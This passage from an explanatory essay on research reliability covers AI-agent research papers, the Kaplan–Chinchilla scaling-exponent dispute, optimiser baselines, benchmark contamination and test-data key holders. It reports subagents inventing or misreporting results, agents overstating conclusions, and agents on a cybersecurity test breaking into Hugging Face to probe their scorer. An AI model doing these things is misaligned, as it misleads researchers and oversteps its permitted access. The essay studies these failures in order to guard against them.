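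The authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. The literature reviews impressed them, and the agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of computation. But the experiments used small, hand-picked or artificial data, and the conclusions went well beyond the results. The alarm agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "highly non-scientific". The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

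The agents gave up on ideas too early. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent dropped all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. Their AI reviewers kept recommending rejection and raised many of the problems that human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent.

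Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. They did find five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught all five. When they repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in most of the same ways.

The study is small, with two questions and five runs, two of which were early trials. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have pushed them to overstate negative results. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Experts with no stake in either paper could grade the agents'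 work alongside human attempts at the same question, without knowing which was which. The faults in the agents' papers were serious enough that the verdicts would probably stand, but blind grading would matter in a closer case.

Neither agent was much use as a rival team. If the original authors had built an alarm that used the model's internals, the agent's negative result would have been no reason to doubt it, because the agent's tests were too weak to support so broad a claim. A physicist with a weak measurement prevents this kind of false conflict by reporting a wide error bar, but the agents' papers had many caveats and no comparable number.

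### How to read disagreement and agreement

When agents disagree about fixed data, the next step is to compare their choices. If grouping the answers by one choice removes most of the spread, as it did for trading volume, the question was ambiguous, and averaging the answers would hide the ambiguity. If agents disagree while following the same complete plan, one of them has probably made a coding error.

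Agreement between agents makes a random slip unlikely, but it is poor evidence that their method is right, because agents built on the same model tend to choose the same method. Agreement between agents that used different methods is stronger evidence, and a supervisor can assign the methods to ensure they differ.

Running many AI analysts is cheap only while the data stay fixed. Each agent in the study of open questions used more than $1,000 of Claude time, over 300 times the cost of a typical first analysis of the stock fund. A rival team that has to train its own models must also pay for the training runs.

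## Rival measurements of a scaling law, and the cost of a second training run

OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 measured the same number and got different results. These two studies are the closest machine learning has come to the Brookhaven and Fermilab measurements. Other researchers found the reasons for the disagreement only in 2024, and in the meantime companies had used the OpenAI figure to decide how large to make their models.

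### How fast the best model size grows

A training budget can pay for a large model that reads a little text or a small model that reads a lot. If *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and *D* is the number of tokens it reads, the number of calculations is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

For each budget *C*, one model size gives the lowest loss. Both teams assumed that this best size grows as a power of the budget:

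best *N* ∝ *C*^*a*

Here *a* is the compute-optimal scaling exponent. Because the budget fixes the product of *N* and *D*, the best amount of data grows as *C*^(1 − *a*).

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and put the exponent at 0.73. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and put it at about 0.50. The difference looks small but has large consequences when a budget grows 100-fold:

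| Study | Exponent | Growth in model size | Growth in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.73 | 100^0.73 ≈ 29 times | 100^0.27 ≈ 3.5 times |
| DeepMind, 2022 | 0.50 | 100^0.50 = 10 times | 100^0.50 = 10 times |

DeepMind tested its figure directly. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and it also did better on most other tests. The comparison showed which team's advice worked better at that scale, but it didn't explain how a competent team had arrived at 0.73.

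### Counting, warmup and tuning

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the gap came from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The learning rate usually rises during a short warmup and then decays. OpenAI had used one long decay schedule for every run, whereas DeepMind matched the schedule to the length of the run. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024, and both found that it accounts for little of the gap.

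Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause. A language model contains an embedding table, which has a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of their parameter counts because the results then followed a cleaner curve. For DeepMind's models, Pearce and Song estimate that

total parameters ≈ *n* + 47,491 × *n*^(1/3)

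where *n* is the count without the table. With *n* at 1 billion, the table adds about 5%. At 10 million it doubles the total, and at 1 million it is nearly five times as large as the rest of the model. As models grow, the rest of the model therefore grows faster than the whole, and leaving out the table makes the exponent too high. OpenAI's smallest model had only 768 parameters outside the table, so the effect was strong across much of its range.

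Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula for the loss to simulate models in OpenAI's size range, leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count. The exponent came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published version of the formula they used. They also trained five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with the table counted and 0.74 without it.

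Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed more than 900 training runs. Using two collections of web text, they first imitated OpenAI's set-up and then changed one part at a time. They started from OpenAI's unadjusted exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had corrected to 0.73 to allow for an unsuitable batch size (the amount of text per training step).

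| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of OpenAI's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Last layer included in the compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuned settings for each model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a prediction of the next token, and it is about as large as the embedding table. OpenAI's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the ideal training run for the smaller models. These models had to be trained on extra text to get past the warmup, so the best model for a small budget was unusually small, and the best size seemed to grow quickly as the budget rose. The fixed batch size caused a related problem because small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

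The two explanations partly overlap. Counting accounts for almost the whole gap in Pearce and Song's analysis but less than half of the drop in Porian and colleagues' experiments, partly because the two groups were explaining different OpenAI figures. When Porian and colleagues combined tuned settings with OpenAI's counting and warmup, they got 0.717, close to the adjusted 0.73.

Both groups knew the answer they hoped to reach. Porian's team made a series of corrections that each moved the exponent towards 0.50 and stopped when they reached that value, much like the physicists who remeasured the electron's charge after Millikan. Porian and colleagues also tuned their models for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind recommends, which could have favoured DeepMind's result, though they estimate that this effect is small.

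Other evidence makes it unlikely that the agreement is only a stopping bias. The shorter warmup and the tuned settings also lowered the loss of small models, which was reason to adopt them regardless of their effect on the exponent. The researchers tuned only on RefinedWeb, yet the exponent on OpenWebText2 also ended near 0.5. A blind version would still have been more convincing. Tuning requires the loss of each run but not the exponent, so the team could easily have settled every correction before anyone fitted the curve.

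### An error in DeepMind's own fit

DeepMind had estimated its exponent in three ways, which gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The third method fitted a formula to the final losses:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

*E* is the loss that no model can remove, and the other two terms are the penalties for too few parameters and too little data. Minimising the loss over *N* and *D* for a fixed budget gives *a* = *β* / (*α* + *β*).

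Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked DeepMind's fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) without training any models. DeepMind hadn't released the data, so the team recovered data for 240 runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their fit gave an exponent of 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, compared with DeepMind's 0.454.

DeepMind had also reported a narrow range of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the study's lead authors confirmed this. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the faulty formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected formula gives about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla.

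The gap between 0.46 and the other two estimates was a visible sign of the mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed the gap and attributed it to a slight curve in the data and to how the fit weighted small runs. This explanation was plausible, and all three estimates were far from OpenAI's 0.73, so there was little pressure to look further.

### Is there one exponent to measure?

The 2024 work settled why the two original teams disagreed, but other teams have since reported a range of exponents. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which is about biases in a common fitting method, collects many of them:

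| Training data | Model | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's early web text | DeepSeek | 0.450 |
| DeepSeek's later web text | DeepSeek | 0.524 |
| OpenWebText2 | DeepSeek | 0.578 |
| Health records | Transformer | 0.58 |
| DNA sequences | Mamba | 0.388 |
| DNA sequences | StripedHyena | 0.483 |
| DNA sequences | Hyena | 0.504 |
| DNA sequences | Transformer++ | 0.552 |

These figures may differ because each combination of data and architecture has its own exponent. DeepSeek attributes its high figure on OpenWebText2 to the quality of the text. But Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on a dataset of the same name. They suspect that DeepSeek ran out of fresh text and repeated some of it, but nobody has settled which explanation is right.

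Some of the variation is probably measurement error. If compute is proportional to model size times data, the exponents for the two must add up to 1. For the DNA models in the table, the sums range from 0.88 to 1.10.

On the opposite reading, a fixed quantity exists once a team states its conditions. Liu and Gore (2026) argue for a strong version of this in *Neural Scaling Universality*. In their theory, the penalties for limited model size and limited data both shrink with an exponent of one-third for any ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models. That gives *a* = ⅓ / (⅓ + ⅓) = ½. Data and architecture change only the coefficients, such as *A* and *B* in DeepMind's formula. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

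Their theory agrees with the Chinchilla data and with Farseer, a separate collection of training runs. Yet *Skaling* (2026) analyses Farseer with a formula in which model size and data interact, and finds that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.57. Only one order of magnitude beyond the data, the recommended number of tokens per parameter differs by a factor of about 10 between the new formula and DeepMind's. The two papers used the same runs, so the disagreement comes from the analysis. *Skaling* concludes that the direction of the trend depends on the data and architecture.

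Even a team that keeps DeepMind's formula can't always get a definite prediction from it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternative fits to four published sets of runs that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When extended to compute budgets 300 times larger than any in the data, the fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much compute they predicted a given loss would require. Some of this difference arose because the standard fitting program often stopped well short of the best match. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible match still differed 75-fold.

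Researchers comparing exponents also have to specify what the exponent describes, because the same term can describe how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues put this exponent at 0.057, while Pearce and Song calculate 0.155 to 0.178 from DeepMind's formula. The figures differ largely because DeepMind's formula first subtracts the loss that no model can remove. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that DeepMind's data give about 0.05 without the subtraction.

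The history suggests that the constant's value depends on the stated conditions. OpenAI's 0.73 fell to about 0.5 once other teams counted every parameter and tuned the small models properly, so it was not a valid measurement of a different kind of model. DeepMind's result has proved fairly robust. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately distorted DeepMind's parameter counts and found that the main results withstood sizable errors. The results were most sensitive to additive or systematic errors, such as leaving out an embedding table. It is still unclear whether the remaining spread, from roughly 0.45 to 0.58 for web text, reflects real differences or imperfect measurements.

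Liu and Gore's exponent may be universal, but their best number of tokens per parameter, which matters for planning a training run, depends on coefficients that vary with the data and architecture. A rival team therefore has to know the first team's data, architecture, tuning, counting rules and range of model sizes before it can tell whether a disagreement comes from an error.

### When every optimiser gets the same tuning

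A research pipeline is more likely to claim that a new method beats an old one than to measure an exponent. Optimisers, the algorithms that decide how to adjust a model's parameters at each step, show how such claims can go wrong. Several papers report that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. At Stanford, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten alternatives under equal conditions. (This Wen did not work on Anthropic's studies.)

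They measured a new optimiser's speed as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the amount the new optimiser needs. They tuned every optimiser by changing one setting at a time, and kept a change only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of data.

AdamW was often poorly tuned in earlier comparisons. Several papers had used a training recipe from GPT-3 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a weak baseline could account for all of a claimed twofold speed-up. Using the same settings for every optimiser isn't fair either, because the optimiser Lion worked best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters during training) of about 0.6, while AdamW needed about 0.1.

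With equal tuning, the best optimisers were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the lead made no difference to benchmark scores. AdamW averaged 67.15% across ten tests, and Muon, one of the strongest alternatives, averaged 66.98%. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But that prediction extends well beyond the data, and the developer of at least one large model, Kimi K2, chose a variant of Muon.

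A rival comparison by Semenov and colleagues (2025) ranked the optimisers differently, with Mars and AdEMAMix ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per step, whereas Wen's team used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier signals, which favours optimisers that average out noise. Wen's team probably used larger batches because it had more processors to keep busy. Both rankings may be right for their own conditions, though the batch-size explanation rests on an initial investigation.

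Hiding the test scores would not have prevented the weak baselines. An agent that invents an optimiser can easily spend a hundred runs tuning it but take AdamW's settings from an old paper. This makes the comparison unfair before anyone sees a result. A pipeline could avoid this by fixing the same number of tuning runs for both methods in advance, or by giving the baseline to a rival team whose task is to make it win.

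### How many runs a comparison needs

Even with fair tuning, a small improvement can be the result of a lucky seed. Suppose the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of *σ*, and a team wants to detect a true difference of *Δ* between two methods. With *n* runs of each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). A two-sided 5% test requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting *Δ* equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

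*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*Δ*)² ≈ 15.7 × (*σ*/*Δ*)²

If the scores vary by 0.5 points from seed to seed and the true difference is 0.3 points, each method needs 15.7 × (0.5/0.3)² ≈ 44 runs, or 88 in all. A difference half as large would need 175 runs of each method. One run of each is enough if the difference is about four times the seed spread and the team already knows that spread from other experiments.

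The price depends on the size of the run. The table below assumes, for illustration, that a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second and costs $3 an hour to rent. The calculation counts for the two large runs come from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Training run | Calculations | Cost of one run | Cost of 88 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour on one processor | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | $1.50 | $132 |
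| Chinchilla's budget | 5.76 × 10²³ | $1.2 million | $106 million |
| A compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | $265 million | $23 billion |

A pipeline has no good reason to use only one seed for the half-hour run. But nobody will pay to repeat a frontier run 88 times, and even one rival run costs as much as the original, however cheaply AI agents can analyse the results. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that training a large model more than once is usually infeasible, and they had only two comparable runs at full scale, Gopher and Chinchilla.

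More seeds also can't fix a faulty setup. If the baseline has the wrong learning rate, 44 runs of it will give a precise estimate of an unfair comparison. Once a team has enough runs to know how much results vary between seeds, it may learn more by having a rival retune the baseline than by running more seeds.

### Cheaper checks

Rerunning an experiment at small scale is often affordable. Each of the scaling experiments by Porian and colleagues took between 1.5 × 10²⁰ and 3.0 × 10²⁰ calculations. At the prices assumed above, that is roughly $320 to $620, although small models use processors less efficiently. Chinchilla's training run took at least 1,900 times as much compute. The small experiments were enough to explain the dispute because OpenAI's mistakes distorted the results of small models most.

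For the same reason, a small rerun may exaggerate a problem or an advantage that fades with size. Porian and colleagues note that careful tuning matters less in larger models. The new optimisers' lead also shrank as models grew, and a method Anthropic's agents developed on small models produced no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4. A rival team should therefore test at least three sizes and report the trend. If the advantage shrinks with each increase in size, there is little reason to expect one in frontier models.

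Sharing the original runs is even cheaper. Porian and colleagues released their data and checkpoints (saved copies of the models), so other teams can repeat the analysis or test the same models on new questions. Besiroglu and colleagues needed only a chart to find DeepMind's fitting error. But everyone who uses the same checkpoints inherits any mistake in the training, just as the Muon g-2 teams all depended on one ring.

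Repeating only part of a run also saves money. Stopping early is risky, though, because Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse as the learning rate decays towards the end of training. Some optimisers improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Early stopping did work for measuring the scaling exponent when Porian and colleagues kept the learning rate constant. They could read results for many budgets from a single run, which halved the cost of the experiment.

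To compare finished models, a rival team could instead start from a shared checkpoint saved before the learning-rate decay and train from there to the end. Repeating this final stretch with several seeds would show how much chance affects it, using a fraction of the compute of a full run. The repeats would not reveal the effects of chance or mistakes earlier in training.

A laboratory can also use a large run it already plans to pay for. Porian and colleagues predicted the loss of a 901-million-parameter model from smaller runs, then trained it once. Its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. If two teams disagree about how a method scales, each could register a forecast for the next large run before it starts. A single result can rule out a forecast that misses by much more than the spread seen in smaller models, though it can't measure seed noise.

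## Who can keep the hidden test data

Most of the safeguards described so far need a key holder, someone who keeps the test answers away from the researchers. In the Muon g-2 experiment, scientists outside the collaboration kept the secret clock setting, which was a single number. A key holder in AI research may have hundreds of questions to protect, and the model has to read them to take the test, often on its developer's computers. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games, both have outside key holders. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had public answers from the start.

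### Answers that models have already read

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, then writes its own repair, which passes if the code satisfies a set of tests hidden from the model. But the projects are public, so the model may have been trained on the original repair, and hiding the tests doesn't prevent this contamination.

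OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from part of a sentence in the bug report, and Gemini 3 Flash output the new code and its exact line numbers from a problem's ID alone.

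GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A success that should have been almost impossible revealed the leak, much as in Luo and colleagues' test with planted noise. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points memory added to any model's score.

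The benchmark also had faulty tests. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name that wasn't in the bug report. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hadn't memorized the answers might not score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and any further gains could have come from memory as easily as from skill.

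OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's problems are broken. Hiding answers that models have already learned doesn't undo the contamination, so a key holder has to start with unpublished questions.

### Who owns FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath from unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems typically take specialists hours or days to solve (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Each has an answer that a program can check, such as a very large number, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

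According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them. It can see all the problems and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI holds back. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal who was paying, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. The Decoder reported that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch AI was still preparing the 50 held-back problems when it published these terms, so no one could have used them to confirm the record when o3 was announced.

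In a discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Under such an agreement, a company could still score each experimental version of a model on the problems and keep the best one, which would turn the benchmark into a validation set. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI did this, but an outsider could not tell if it had.

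The 50 held-back solutions can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model solves half the problems. The difference between its scores on the 250 problems OpenAI can see in full and on the other 50 has a standard error of

√(0.25 / 250 + 0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.077, or 7.7 points.

An unfair advantage of less than about 15 points could therefore be mistaken for chance. OpenAI also has the statements of those 50 problems, so it could in principle ask its own mathematicians to solve them.

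### Errors in 42% of the problems

In 2024, a second review of a random sample of FrontierMath found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350. (Epoch AI had added 50 harder problems to the first 300.)

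The early estimate was probably low because the first reviewers missed errors, the later problems were worse, or Epoch AI applied a stricter standard in 2026. An unlucky sample is a very unlikely explanation. If 42% of problems have errors, a random sample of 20 will include at most one flawed problem only about three times in 10,000.

Secrecy made these mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could read only 12 of the problems, and a model that gave the right answer to a problem whose answer key was wrong lost the point. But SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, so openness alone doesn't expose errors quickly. In both cases somebody had to pay for a careful review. Anyone can choose to pay for a review of a public benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-Bench Pro, but an independent review of FrontierMath would require OpenAI's permission.

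Every extra reviewer could leak the problems, and using an AI reviewer that runs on a company's servers exposes them to that company. A key holder could catch many errors earlier by having a second mathematician solve each problem without seeing the first answer, as a rival team would. This would be expensive because each problem takes hours or days.

Epoch AI's newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, has no answers to hide because nobody had solved any of its 68 problems when Epoch AI chose them. Models have to submit proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. According to Epoch AI, 50 of the problems already had a Lean version and an AI system translated the other 18, so a problem could still be mistranslated.

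People or AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems. Epoch AI checks for contamination by comparing the dates of these solutions with the date each model's training data ends. As of October 29, 2026, for every model it had tested, the cutoff date its developer published was earlier than the first solution. Testing on unsolved problems works only where a program can verify an answer that nobody knows yet. It doesn't work for a new training method, because the method's benefit has to be measured on data.

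### What ARC-AGI exposes during a test

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI, designs tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard. In its latest version, the player gets a small game without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Solutions that take fewer moves score higher. If a level takes people 10 moves and a model 100, the model earns (10/100)² = 1% for that level. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), divides the games into three sets:

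| Set | Games | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | Companies whose models the foundation tests, while the test is running |
| Fully private | 55 | A very small number of partners, for the competition |

To test a commercial model, the ARC Prize Foundation has to send the state of the game to the company's servers at every turn and receive the model's moves. The company isn't given the solutions, but a record of a successful game would contain one. The foundation therefore requires the company to agree not to keep any of the data. It also keeps web search off, because a search query could put part of a task on the web. Its testing policy doesn't describe any way to verify that a company has deleted the data, and the foundation acknowledges that some leakage is possible.

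The agreement does give the foundation a reason to refuse a test. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to its new model Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to detect misuse. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its hidden games on the model. ARC Prize later gave a figure of about 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models, according to The Decoder. In September, Anthropic introduced a system meant to give customers the same privacy as zero retention. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* attributes this change to customer complaints.

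ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Everyone can study the public tasks, so a narrowing gap could mean that models have begun to learn the hidden ones too. The gap is harder to interpret for the new games. The paper describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but according to the testing policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. If the policy is right, a leak would widen the gap.

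A company can also prepare a model for hidden tasks without seeing them. In the older ARC puzzles, numbers stand for colours. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned them or named the benchmark. This suggests that Google's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. It doesn't show that hidden puzzles leaked, because the colour code is public. A company could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, so the foundation made the private games in the new version unlike the public ones.

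The fully private set never goes to a company's servers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the equivalent set from the previous year's competition as "theoretically free from leakage". The competition runs on the website Kaggle, where entrants submit programs. According to ARC Prize, the live leaderboard in 2025 used the semi-private set, and the organisers scored the private set only once, after the contest closed. Teams also had to publish their programs before they received that score, so the process was close to a physicist's unblinding.

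### One model, two scores

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model writes notes to itself and carries them from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

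| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra did better in OpenAI's harness than it did at maximum effort in the standard one. Both scores are valid, but the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while OpenAI's harness measures what Astra can do with its maker's tools. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored its 7.8% in the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness. Many reports instead used the 99.9% Astra scored in OpenAI's harness.

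The foundation's paper had said that official scores would use no special harness. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported much higher scores for GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own settings. By September the foundation was reporting both kinds of score, clearly labelled, and had kept the old measure. But a company had seen a disappointing score and argued for different conditions, which is the kind of change that preregistration is meant to expose. A research pipeline can do the same if it can choose its harness after seeing the score, even when the test questions are well hidden.

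The foundation also needs to be checked against its own rules. Its testing policy caps each run at $10,000, yet the Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. Exceeding the cap probably didn't harm the results, and the foundation published the costs itself. Three outside academics review the policy but not every result. The foundation accepts donations from AI companies and says donors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over testing.

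### Comparing the key holders

The table's entries for a government body are expectations, since no government body keeps the hidden test data for any of the benchmarks above. According to ARC Prize, the US government has asked several agencies, including the standards institute NIST, to lead work on the science of evaluation.

| Key holder | What it can leak | Interest in the result | Who can check it |
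|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, under instruction not to look | Everything, because it can open the files | Strong, if its task is to raise the score | Its operator, using access logs that the agent can't edit |
| A separate program | Whatever the scores reveal, or everything if the agent breaks in | None of its own, though its operator may have one | Anyone with access to its code and logs |
| Another team in the company | Questions, answers and hints, in files or conversation | Shares the company's interest in a good result | Managers, or an auditor whom the company admits |
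| An outside institute | Questions, each time it tests a company's model, and answers if a funder has a right to them | Needs donations and access to new models | Its board and advisers, with outsiders limited to the public questions |
| A competition host | Scores on the live leaderboard, and questions if an entry can send data out | Wants a popular contest, but has little reason to favour one entrant | Entrants, and anyone who reruns the published programs |
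| A government body | Questions, to contractors or other agencies | May want domestic companies to do well | Legislators, courts and public auditors, within secrecy rules |

Telling the agent not to look at the test data is the weakest safeguard, because even a person who approves the unblinding, as in JFC, can't know whether the agent has already looked. A separate program that holds the data is cheap and fast enough for a pipeline that needs hundreds of scores, and Anthropic's August study used one. The program must be strongly protected from the agents it scores. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR investigated and judged that they were mainly trying to understand how their scorer worked.

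For routine research, a program run by another team is probably the best option a company has, since an outside institute can't approve every experiment. A public claim needs more independence. FrontierMath had an outside key holder, but one of the companies taking the test owned most of the answers. An institute that takes a company's money can avoid this by keeping ownership of the questions and publishing the terms before the first score.

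### Hashes, split keys and secure enclaves

Cryptography can replace some of the trust in a key holder. The simplest tool is a hash, the short code that earlier sections described for preregistered plans. The key holder publishes the hash of the answer file before the test and the file itself afterwards. If the file's hash matches the published one, nobody changed an answer after seeing the results. The file should also include a long random string. Ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, so without the string an agent could learn the answers by hashing every possible file until one matched.

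A published hash shows whether the test answers have changed, but not whether they are right or whether anyone else has a copy. A hash of FrontierMath's first version would have matched despite the errors in it. Correcting those errors would have required a new hash, so everyone could have seen that the answers had changed.

A split key prevents one person from opening the file alone. The key holder encrypts the questions and divides the decryption key among three parties, any two of whom can rebuild it. Suppose the key is 7. The key holder picks a random number, say 4, and uses it as the slope of a line:

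*y* = 7 + 4*x*

The company gets 11, the line's value at *x* = 1. An institute gets 15, the value at *x* = 2, and a university gets 19, the value at *x* = 3. If the institute and the university combine their shares, they can see that the line rises by 4 at each step and trace it back to the key at *x* = 0, which is 15 − 2 × 4 = 7. The company can't find the key from its share alone, because many lines pass through its one point and they give different keys. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that a single share gives no information about the key.

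Under this scheme, no single party can rebuild the key from its own share, and the file can still be opened if one share is lost. The scheme doesn't stop two parties from colluding, or the person who created the key from keeping a copy. Once two parties have opened the file for a test, whoever runs the test may be able to read the questions.

A secure enclave deals with that last problem. It is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program running inside, and the key holder releases the decryption key only if that program is approved. In principle, ARC Prize could then rely on hardware instead of a company's promise to delete the games. The company would have to run its model inside enclaves too, which is harder for a model spread over many processors. If the chip has no flaw and its manufacturer is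 honest, the signed statement proves which program handled the questions. It doesn't prove that the program is well designed, and an approved scorer could still print the answers.

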